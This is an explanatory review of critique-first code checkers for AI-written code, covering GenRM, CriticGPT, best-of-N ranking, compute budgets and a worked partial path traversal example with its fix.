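# Critique-before-verdict checkers for finding subtle flaws in AI-written code

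## What a code checker does and the two ways to build one

A code checker is a model that reads code written by a person or another model, along with some account of what the code should do, and judges whether it is correct or safe. Researchers also call these systems verifiers, rankers, reward models and critics. Most are language models (programs trained to predict the next piece of a text) that have been trained further on right and wrong answers. There are two main ways to build one. A discriminative classifier reads the code in one pass and returns a score. A generative checker produces text, and some write a critique explaining what is wrong with the code, or why nothing is, before giving a verdict. Supporters of critique-first checkers claim that they catch flaws that classifiers miss. The best-known result behind that claim comes from mathematics, so how much of it holds for code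 is an open question.

The demand for checkers comes from the volume of AI-written code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposed changes, which a colleague normally reads before they enter the codebase) carried a label attributing them to AI. Since early 2025, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers reverted changes at a steady rate, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But they can revert a faulty change only if somebody notices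 the defect, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects and incidents.

A subtle flaw is a defect in code that looks right and passes most ordinary tests. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company and asked how often reviewers met code that was "subtly incorrect". Of those who answered, 27% met it at least half the time. 40% said it had become more common since AI-assisted authoring began, and 26% said less common. One interviewee described a change that fixed the reported problem but also broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team realised only after the change had gone in. These are impressions, not counts of bugs, but they support making subtle flaws the target of a code checker.

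### Where a checker is used

One use of a checker is to rank candidate solutions. A code-writing model can attempt the same task many times, and often some attempts are right even when the first is wrong. Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and keeping the one the checker scores highest. *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, solved 4% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each, and 24% if any of 100 attempts counted. A perfect checker choosing among those 100 attempts would reach 24%, but no checker could exceed that, because best-of-N returns a flawed program when all N candidates are flawed.

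A checker can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces code, receives a score for it, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Tests usually supply that score. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running the code wherever that takes few resources and not treating substitutes such as textual similarity as evidence of correctness. The argument for using a checker is that a graded score can separate two attempts that both pass or both fail the tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that training with such a checker led to a result 3 percentage points higher on a benchmark of software repair tasks than training with rewards from execution alone. It also reports that a checker that is good at picking the best attempt is not necessarily good for training.

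The third use is the familiar one of reviewing a proposed change and commenting on it for the developers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 93% of developers had seen comments from an AI review bot. A score alone is of limited help to developers because they have to find the problem and decide whether it is real.

Inala and colleagues give several reasons to check code with a model instead of running it. To run it, somebody has to write tests for every task, and the program's dependencies have to be in place. Code under development is often too incomplete to run, and running unknown code is a security risk. A program can also pass the available tests and fail on others.

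### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a web service lets users read files from the folder `/srv/data` and nowhere else. An AI model writes this function:

```python
import os

BASE = "/srv/data"

def open_user_file(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
    if not path.startswith(BASE):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return open(path)
```

The code joins the user's text to the base folder, resolves the result to a real location, and refuses anything that does not begin with `/srv/data`. This handles the well-known attacks. If a path uses `..` to go up one folder, `realpath` works out where it ends up before the check runs. The check also stops absolute paths, which remove the base folder from the result because `join` discards everything before an absolute segment, according to the documentation of Python's *os.path* module.

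| Name the user supplies | Where it leads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` | `/srv/data/report.txt` | accepted, rightly |
| `../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | refused, rightly |
| `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | refused, rightly |
| `../data-private/keys.txt` | `/srv/data-private/keys.txt` | accepted, wrongly |

A careful developer might write only the first three tests. The fourth input gets through because `startswith` compares characters rather than folders, and `/srv/data-private` begins with `/srv/data`. Ending the prefix with a separator would block this input, as would using `commonpath`, which returns the deepest folder that two paths share (here, `/srv`). Python's documentation recommends `commonpath` for this purpose and calls the character-by-character alternative "not secure".

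The mistake is common enough in published software to have a name, partial path traversal. GitHub describes it, with a Java example, in the documentation for its code-scanning tool CodeQL. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* recounts how a security researcher found it in a program that gives AI assistants access to chosen folders on a computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the public record of that flaw, rates its severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10. The advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Open WebUI* matches the example almost exactly. The program blocked deep traversal and absolute paths but let through sibling folders whose names began with `cache`. CVELogic's *Jupyter Server* demonstrates the same mistake with a folder called `test` and a neighbour called `testtest`. These cases don't show that the mistake is specific to AI-written code, and a conventional scanner with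 a rule for the pattern can find it without a language model. It is a useful example because it is a small, real flaw that is easy to explain.

### A number, or a critique and then a verdict

Given the task and the function, a classifier might return 0.94. That figure is its estimate of the probability that the code is correct, and in this invented case the estimate is badly wrong. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, set out the standard construction. The model computes a single number z from the problem and the solution, and a formula squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

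r = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then penalises the model by −log r when the solution is correct and by −log(1 − r) when it is not. For a score of 0.94, the penalty is about 0.06 on a correct function and about 2.8 on a flawed one, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The label is one bit per program and contains no information about where the flaw is, so the model has to learn which features of the code correlate with the label.

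A critique-first checker might return this instead:

> The function resolves the path before checking it, so it rejects `../../etc/passwd`. But the check compares strings and `BASE` does not end in a separator, so `../data-private/keys.txt`, which resolves to `/srv/data-private/keys.txt`, passes. Verdict: incorrect.

A generative checker can also give a numerical score. After it writes the critique, it is asked a question such as whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next word. The model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the critique becomes part of the input to the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict could not affect it. A generative checker that answers "Yes" or "No" without a critique also loses this benefit, and in practice it is close to a classifier.

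The checker could also have written a fluent defence of the vulnerable function, saying that it resolves the path first, that traversal is therefore impossible, and that the code is correct. Or it could have criticised the function for not handling missing files and returned "incorrect", which is the right verdict for a reason unrelated to the flaw. A classifier's score of 0.06 would also be right but unhelpful, because the developer would know to distrust the function but not why.

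### Counting what a checker catches

Suppose a checker reads 200 functions, 20 of which contain a subtle flaw, with these results:

| | Checker reports a flaw | Checker reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound code | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the checker reports, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws, 12 of 30, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound code it wrongly flags, 18 of 180, or 10%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a checker that never reported anything would be right on 90% of the functions, while this one is right on 174 of 200, or 87%.

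Precision also depends heavily on how common flaws are. A checker with 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate has 86% precision on a test set where half the functions are flawed. If only one function in a hundred is flawed, precision drops to about 6%, or roughly sixteen false alarms for each real flaw found. Many test sets are balanced but most codebases probably are not, so a precision figure means little without the proportion of flawed functions in the code it was measured on.

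Best-of-N tests only how a checker ranks candidates, so a checker that overrates all of them can still do well if it gives the correct one the highest score. Turning scores into verdicts also requires a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off increases both recall and false alarms. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence about how many flaws a checker would report in review.

### From scores to critiques

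Classifiers came first. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems, marked each solution by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. Picking the top-scored of 100 new solutions helped about as much as making the solver thirty times larger. Small classifiers worked well alongside much larger solvers, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the classifiers used "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking thoroughly. Results got worse beyond 400 candidates, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the classifier scored highly. The marking scheme also counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number by bad reasoning. Labelling code by its test results has the same weakness. The path check passes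 its ordinary tests, so it would enter the training data as an example of good code and mislead either kind of checker.

Inala and colleagues, at Microsoft, applied the classifier approach to code. They ran sampled programs against tests and trained a small model to predict the outcome without running the program. Their best versions also predicted the type of failure, such as an index out of range or an output of the wrong type, which is a step towards an explanation but is limited to a fixed list of types. With this ranker, the share of problems that Codex's top-ranked program solved rose from 26% to 39.6% on their validation set, which contained only problems for which Codex had produced at least one correct program in 100. On the test set, which was not filtered this way, the share rose from 3.8% to 4.5%. They compared classifiers with no ranking and did not test a model that writes critiques.

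Critiques were first used to help people judge work that is hard to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on human-written critiques of summaries. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When a summary's writer had deliberately planted a flaw, readers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. These results are about helping human readers find flaws in prose, not code. OpenAI later applied the idea to code with CriticGPT. Zhang and colleagues trained a critique-first checker for mathematics on synthetic rationales, which are model-written explanations of why a solution is right or wrong.

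### Three questions for the evidence

There is decent reason to think that writing a critique before the verdict helps. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model trained to answer school problems without any working solved 5.2% of them, against 20.6% with the working written out. But checking may be different from solving. A fair test would give a classifier and a critique-first checker the same underlying model and the same labelled solutions, since otherwise a gain could come from a stronger model. Even in a matched test, the critique-first checker would use far more computation per answer.

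Writing a critique before the verdict might well help a checker find flaws in code, but success at redoing arithmetic does not establish that. A school maths problem has one final number and a handful of steps to redo, while a function has a result for every possible input. The path check gives the right result for nearly all of them, and to catch its flaw, a checker has to come up with a neighbouring folder that appears nowhere in the code.

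A verdict may rest on something the critique leaves out. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could point to the flaw. They found no clear trend of the gap closing as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. A developer who trusted the complaint about missing files, for example, would add an error message to the path check but leave `/srv/data-private` open.

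## The generative verifier and the mathematics tests behind the claim

The claim about critique-first checkers rests largely on GenRM, a method that Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. They reported that synthetic rationales were enough to teach a checker to find subtle errors in mathematics. They did not test the method on code, and their conclusion lists coding as future work.

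The GenRM experiment is still useful because it comes close to a fair test of classifiers against generative checkers. Zhang and colleagues trained both from the same Gemma models, on solutions to the same mathematics problems. The models are now dated. Gemma models are small open models from Google, and the ones used here had 2 to 9 billion parameters. The solutions they judged came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which solved only 73% of a set of grade-school problems at the first attempt.

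### How GenRM computes a score

The main baseline was a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, which sums −log r over correct solutions and −log(1 − r) over incorrect ones, where r is the classifier's score. Half the training solutions were correct, so a model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

In the simplest version of GenRM, the model reads the problem x, the solution y and a question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Training raises the probability of "Yes" after a correct solution and of "No" after an incorrect one. The score is the probability of "Yes" given everything the model has read:

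direct score = p(Yes | x, y, I)

This version writes no critique. The critique-first version first gets the instruction "Let's verify step by step" and writes a critique v. The question comes after that:

critique score = p(Yes | x, y, v, I)

Because generation involves chance, a second run on the same solution produces a different critique and perhaps a different score. GenRM therefore averages over K critiques, v1 to vK:

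averaged score = [p(Yes | x, y, v1, I) + … + p(Yes | x, y, vK, I)] / K

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, though it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. They set K = 32 unless otherwise stated, so most of the GenRM results use 32 critiques of each candidate solution.

Both versions of GenRM were also trained to write correct solutions, a task weighted a quarter as much as checking in the mathematics experiments. This training improved the checking, but too much of it made the checking worse. The classifier's loss has no equivalent term.

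### Where the rationales came from

To train a model to write critiques, Zhang and colleagues used example critiques from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which also wrote the solutions. It produced 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues released. An automatic check of the final answer marked each solution correct or incorrect, and the training set included at most 16 of each per problem.

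Zhang and colleagues then prompted Gemini to grade these solutions as a maths teacher. They gave it the problem, the solution and a reference solution, and told it to use the reference to find any wrong step and to finish with "Yes" or "No". They discarded every rationale whose verdict disagreed with the automatic mark.

Discarding rationales with wrong verdicts is a weak filter by itself, because a model that guesses is right half the time, and many of the surviving rationales would have reached the right verdict by luck. With the reference solution in view, Gemini could find an error by comparing two solutions, which is much easier than finding it unaided. Zhang and colleagues trained checkers on rationales written with and without the reference and found that the reference improved the checkers significantly. Any model-written solution with the right final answer could serve as the reference,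 so it didn't have to come from a person or a stronger model.

The automatic marks were also unreliable, because some solutions reach the right number by bad reasoning and the answer check sometimes rejects a correct answer. As a second filter, Zhang and colleagues kept rationales only for solutions where more than half of the rationales agreed with the mark. This is sensible, but it probably also removes some of the hardest cases, where most rationales miss a real error.

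In training, the checker was given only the problem and the solution, as it would be in use, but its target was the rationale that Gemini had written with the reference. It therefore had to learn to produce the comparison without the reference. In the published examples, it does this under the heading "Expected Answer", where it works out a step for itself and compares the result with the solution. That is a good method for arithmetic, where each step has one right value. It's less clear what the "expected answer" would be for a line of code such as the prefix test in the path check, which does exactly what it appears to do and is wrong only for certain folder names.

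More rationales per solution also helped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the checker less likely to learn the mistakes in any single rationale.

### What the tests measured

The most quoted result is a rise from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K. Gemini wrote 16 solutions to each of about 1,300 test problems, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma checker picked one. But 73% is the success rate of a single solution with no checker, so the 20-point rise combines the benefit of having any checker with that of having it write critiques. Separating the two effects requires the classifier's result, which the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) estimates from the published chart at about 91%.

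The table below gives the percentage of problems solved in each test. The word "about" marks the survey's chart readings. MATH500 is a set of 500 high-school competition problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The checkers were trained only on grade-school problems.

| Test | One solution, no checker | Classifier chooses | GenRM with critiques chooses | Margin over classifier |
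|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.0 | about 91 | 93.4 | about 2.4 |
| MATH500 | 28.0 | about 39 | 44.6 | about 5.6 |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 1.3 |
| MMLU college mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 3.1 |
| MMLU abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 3.5 |

On GSM8K the classifier accounts for about 18 of the 20 points gained. The margins on other tests are also modest, but they all favor the generative verifier and tend to be larger on harder problems that are less like the training problems. *GRAM* (2025), a study of reward models in general, found a similar pattern. The classifier did better on test data that resembled its training data, and the generative model did better on unfamiliar data. *GRAM* attributes this to classifiers overfitting. If the pattern holds for code, critiques should help most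 with unusual flaws.

The largest rise was on two string puzzles, joining the last letters of words and sorting words alphabetically, where the average went from 5% to 45.3%. The survey reports about 37% for the classifier. A short program wrote the training rationales for these puzzles, so they contained no mistakes, and the resulting checker performed nearly as well as a perfect one. This result is an upper bound on how much good rationales can help on tasks where a program can write them.

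These are all best-of-N results, which depend on how well a checker ranks solutions. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each checker was right about individual solutions to the competition problems, and the generative checkers beat the classifiers at all three model sizes. This accuracy measure still counts missed errors and false alarms together.

One of their examples shows what a subtle error in mathematics looks like. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution missed the word "each", so it priced the pair at $8 instead of $16 and gave Tim's savings as $42 instead of $34. The classifier scored this solution 0.999, while the GenRM checker calculated the bundle's price as $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

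Zhang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their point, so it isn't evidence of how often such reversals happen. Other examples are less clear-cut. For a solution to a competition problem that contained an algebra mistake, the classifier gave 0.827 and GenRM gave 0.438, which is low enough to reject the solution but not with much confidence. Another solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gave the result as 12%. GenRM's critique found that error and reached the right verdict, but it also marked the previous step as incorrect, even though its own calculation gave the same total of 7.5 hours. A developer who received a similar critique of code would have to deal with a false bug report as well as a real one.

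### The version that wrote nothing

The most informative comparison in the GenRM experiments is between the critique-first version and a direct version that answered "Yes" or "No" without a critique. Zhang and colleagues found that the direct version did about as well as the classifier or slightly better. Both versions expressed the verdict as a word, which is the kind of output the model could already produce, and both had also trained on writing correct solutions. Since the direct version gained little over the classifier from these two advantages, most of the critique-first version's lead came from writing the critique before the verdict.

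That conclusion needs some care, because the critique-first version differed from the classifier in more than one way. It trained on whole rationales, which contain far more information than a one-word label, and it usually had 32 attempts at each solution. The number of attempts does not seem to be the whole explanation, since a single critique per solution beat the classifier on college mathematics. But training on rationales might help a model even if it never writes any when checking solutions, and comparing these two versions cannot rule that out.

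Writing a critique did not help much without training. Zhang and colleagues also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge solutions, with 32 critiques per solution. It did worse than the Gemma checkers, which were weaker models but had been trained for the task. The evidence supports using a trained critic, but it doesn't imply that asking any language model to explain itself will make it a good checker.

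### Why more critiques stop helping

Averaging the scores from several critiques works well when their errors are independent. If one critique contains an arithmetic mistake and the next does not, their average score is closer to the truth than a typical single score. With K independent critiques, the variance of the error (the average squared distance from its mean) falls to 1/K of its value for a single critique. On GSM8K, averaging two critiques was enough to beat a single critique written by always choosing the most likely next word.

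Critiques from the same model are not independent in this sense. Suppose each critique's score has an error with variance σ², and any two critiques of the same solution have errors with correlation ρ. Adding up K errors gives a variance of Kσ² from the individual terms and K(K − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by K², because the average divides the sum by K, gives:

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

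The second term shrinks as K grows but the first does not, so adding critiques cannot reduce the variance below ρ times the single-critique value. For ρ = 0.3, which is an illustrative value and not a measurement from GenRM, four critiques reduce the variance to 0.475 of the single-critique value, and 32 reduce it to 0.3 + 0.7/32, or about 0.32. If the 32 critiques were independent, they would reduce it to about 0.03. The 32 correlated critiques therefore reduce the variance about as much as three independent ones would.

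The correlation comes from mistakes that a model repeats on every run. Rerunning the checker changes its wording and its occasional errors, but not its knowledge. If a checker has not learned that `startswith` compares characters and not folders, it will approve the function in nearly all of its 32 critiques of the path check, and the average will strongly favor the wrong verdict. Averaging therefore works better against occasional errors than against gaps in knowledge, and such gaps are probably why checkers miss many subtle flaws in code.

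### Repeats with newer models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, repeated the comparison with later base models. They trained classifiers and generative checkers under a common protocol, with the reasoning model QwQ-32B writing the rationales. The generative checkers again did better in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam covering 14 fields, a generative checker that judged each solution as a whole gave consistent gains in every field. This is the best evidence that the advantage extends beyond mathematics. But each generative score averaged 16 critiques in mathematics and 10 on MMLU-Pro, so the generative checkers again used far more computation than the classifiers.

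Lee and colleagues also tested checkers that give a verdict on each step and stop at the first mistake. The generative version did well in mathematics but was not competitive in the wider test. They attribute this to errors adding up over a long solution. For example, a checker that accepts 98% of correct steps would pass a flawless 30-step solution only about 55% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Such a checker also rejects solutions in which an early mistake is later corrected.

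The evidence for step-by-step critiques is stronger in mathematics. According to *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), a generative checker trained on 8,000 step labels outperformed classifiers trained on about a hundred times as many. On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions for testing checkers, it led by up to 8 points of F1, which combines precision and recall. Labels that mark where a flaw is are expensive to collect, so needing fewer of them would be an advantage for code as well.

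### When critiques count towards the budget

GenRM needs fewer solutions than the classifier but more checks. On the competition problems, Zhang and colleagues report that it matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with only 5 solutions, 6.4 times fewer. But at 32 critiques per solution, those 5 solutions require 160 critiques, while the classifier checks each of its 32 solutions once. On GSM8K, GenRM needed only 1.2 times fewer solutions.

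Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, charged the critiques to the budget. Their rival method was majority voting among solutions, which takes the most common final answer and needs no checker. Their trained checker's critiques could be twice as long as the solutions, so the cost of S solutions with V critiques each, measured in solutions, is:

C = S × (1 + 2V)

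Generating eight solutions with 32 critiques each therefore takes as much computation as generating 520 solutions. When Singhi and colleagues counted only solutions, a GenRM checker built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. When they counted the critiques too, it needed 8 times as much computation as voting to match it and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. A reasoning model that both solved and checked, without special training, needed 4 times as much to match voting.

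Critiques helped more on hard problems. With large amounts of computation, GenRM's relative improvement over voting reached 30% on the hardest competition problems. On AIME 2024, an advanced high-school competition, it nearly doubled voting's score, using 256 times the computation. Singhi and colleagues also found that the best way to use ten times as much computation is to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques per solution.

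Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, directly compared a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter checker that writes long critiques. They used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with solutions written by a model of Heimdall's size. Choosing the solution the classifier scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for plain voting. Letting the classifier's scores influence the vote raised accuracy to as much as 69.1%.

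Scoring 32 solutions with the classifier took 2% of the computation used to write them, while critiquing each one once with Heimdall took over 50% more computation than writing them. About 24 minutes on a single graphics processor was enough to write 32 solutions and score them all with the classifier, or to write 8 and check each twice with Heimdall. Montgomery and colleagues combined both methods with voting. The classifier did better with less than 22.5 minutes of processing time. With more time, extra solutions helped less and Heimdall did better. Heimdall worked best with only two critiques per solution.

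The headline figure is a 15.3-point advantage for the classifier at a budget of 13.8 minutes. At 15.7 minutes, the advantage was 2.8 points, which is less than one problem out of 30. The two checkers also had different base models, so the experiment matched their computation but not their ability. It is good evidence about how to use a limited computation budget on competition problems, but weak evidence about which kind of checker is better at judging a given solution.

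In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) found smaller differences when each method chose among 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems. A 72-billion-parameter classifier scored 66.8%, voting 68.4%, and QwQ-32B, prompted to critique each solution separately, 69.1%. They suspect the classifier did worse because it had trained on a different kind of solution. QwQ scored 72.1% when it was shown up to 16 solutions at once and asked for the best, and 73.4% with eight repeats. This method also beat voting when both used 16 model runs. Generating eight solutions and using eight runs to select among them scored 69.5%, compared with 66.8% for voting among 16 solutions. So some of the computation that critiques require may come from judging each solution separately.

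Much of this saving depends on voting, which requires correct solutions to end in the same number. Two correct versions of the path check might share hardly any lines, so a vote can't match them without running the code. A reviewer of a pull request also has only one candidate, and savings on checking don't provide more. The time each check takes still matters. For a single AIME solution, Montgomery and colleagues' classifier took 0.05 seconds and two Heimdall critiques took about nine minutes. Although critiques of ordinary code may well be shorter, a team might accept a wait like that for a change to an access check but not for every commit.

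## Critics trained on deliberately inserted bugs and rated by people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of whether critiques find real bugs in code. It studied CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer. It gives no verdict, so the study covers only the critique-writing half of a critique-first checker. The study mostly compares CriticGPT with human reviewers and ordinary ChatGPT, and a classifier appears only in an appendix.

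OpenAI wanted the critic for its training of ChatGPT, which relies partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method rewards the model according to contractors' ratings of its answers, so a contractor who overlooks a bug rewards the model for writing it.

### How contractors inserted the bugs

GenRM's training labels came from checking a final number. ChatGPT's answers to programming questions usually have no such number, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs whose location and nature would be known. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. In the published example, a function returns a list of n empty lists, and the contractor replaced `[[] for _ in range(n)]` with `[[]] * n`. Both versions look right when printed, but the second holds n references to a single list,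 so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the research team. The rule was fairly lenient, since a critic that finds a bug 70% of the time would still miss it at least once in three attempts about two-thirds of the time. It mainly excluded bugs that the critic found nearly every time. OpenAI updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors tested some bugs against ordinary ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

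Known bugs help mainly by making critiques easier to rate. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of unaltered code was better, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a specific bug and could check whether each critique mentioned it. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any inserted bugs, which did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs. They suspect that disagreement between raters had produced a poor training signal. GPT-4 rated the critiques in place of people in this comparison, so the result is less certain than the main ones, but the difference was large.

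The published token counts imply that the training data contained about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. This is a small dataset for a language model, but a contractor had to understand the program in each altered answer well enough to add a bug that was hard to notice.

### How the critic learned from rankings

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick (a trivial complaint), how concise it was, and how good it was overall. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings and used its scores as the reward when training the critic.

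CriticGPT learned from people's rankings, and people wrote the descriptions of the inserted bugs. Its results therefore support training a critic on known flaws, but they provide little evidence about whether synthetic rationales, such as the model-written explanations GenRM learned to imitate, would work as well.

### Trading completeness against invented bugs

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but it is also more likely to include an invented one. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. Its comments were more often right, but on natural bugs it could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time the critic reviews an answer:

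1. The critic has to begin a comment by quoting part of the code, and it generates four possible continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The critic has to add another comment to each of those two, again in four different ways, which gives eight new critiques. The search keeps the best two again.
4. After three rounds of this, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search returns the one with the highest combined score.

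The combined score adds a bonus for each quoted passage:

combined score = reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

A higher λ favors critiques with more comments. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has four comments and a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.2, the shorter critique wins, 1.4 to 1.2. With λ = 0.5, the longer one wins, 2.4 to 2.0. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced between two and five comments on average, and used the four-comment setting for most results. Changing λ doesn't require retraining the critic.

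The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole rating process at each setting. The best setting also depends on who reads the critique. A paid rater can spend an hour discarding bad comments, but a developer with other work to do may stop reading the comments altogether. OpenAI later prioritized precision over recall in the code reviewer it trained as part of its Codex models.

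### Bugs that paid reviewers missed

The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Raters who did not know where each critique came from preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's more than 80% of the time.

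McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to their shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries or the difficulty of the bugs. A reviewer who stops after finding one real problem will often be rated below a critic that lists four. McAleese and colleagues also expect that some people could beat the critic. The comparison used typical paid raters reading unfamiliar snippets, and developers who know their own codebase might do better.

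Critique training also had a large effect compared with using a bigger model. McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and extrapolated from the trend to estimate that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. They call this estimate naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, which closely resembled CriticGPT's training data.

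One published sample contains the same mistake as the path check. GPT-4 had to write a function that opens files only inside `/safedir`, and it compared the path with the folder name using `startswith`. CriticGPT warned that users could get around this "by naming directories similarly" and recommended `commonpath`. Its warning about symlinks, which are files that point to other locations, was also correct because GPT-4 used `abspath`, which does not follow them. But the critique also claimed that opening the file in read mode could create vulnerabilities, which is a weak objection to a function that only had to return a file. OpenAI selected this sample, so it doesn't show how often a critic finds the flaw.

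### What the 63% figure compares

The abstract of the paper states that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of the work, gives 63% as the rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct. The results in the paper's appendix happen to be almost identical:

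| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |

These rates count a tie as half a win, and they measure preference rather than bugs found. The 60% in the last row is the rate at which another contractor preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help, though the announcement describes it as people with CriticGPT "outperforming" people without it. The contractor could have preferred the assisted critique because it found an extra bug or because it was clearer.

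CriticGPT's advantage over people was much smaller on natural bugs, at 63% compared with more than 80% on inserted ones. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, and each had already been caught by a contractor rating ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were subtle but artificial, so neither set represents the natural bugs that people overlook, for which a checker is most needed.

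In another experiment, closer to that case, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critique reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This is good evidence that the critic found faults people had missed, but most of these answers were not code. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

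The natural bugs also showed that, without the search, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs in its training data. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs that look more like a model's own mistakes.

### People and critic together

CriticGPT invented more bugs and raised more nitpicks than human reviewers did. It did so less often than ordinary ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as still "quite high". In the combined condition, OpenAI gave each contractor a review prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. The contractor could keep, delete or edit these comments and add others.

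Reviews that people wrote with CriticGPT's help were more complete than those written alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than unaided reviews. For a given level of completeness, people working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone could at any search setting.

People did this mostly by deleting comments. They added comments less often than they kept or removed the critic's, which suggests they were filtering the critique more than searching the code themselves. The filtering sometimes failed. OpenAI said in its announcement that contractors made labelling mistakes after seeing bugs the critic had invented.

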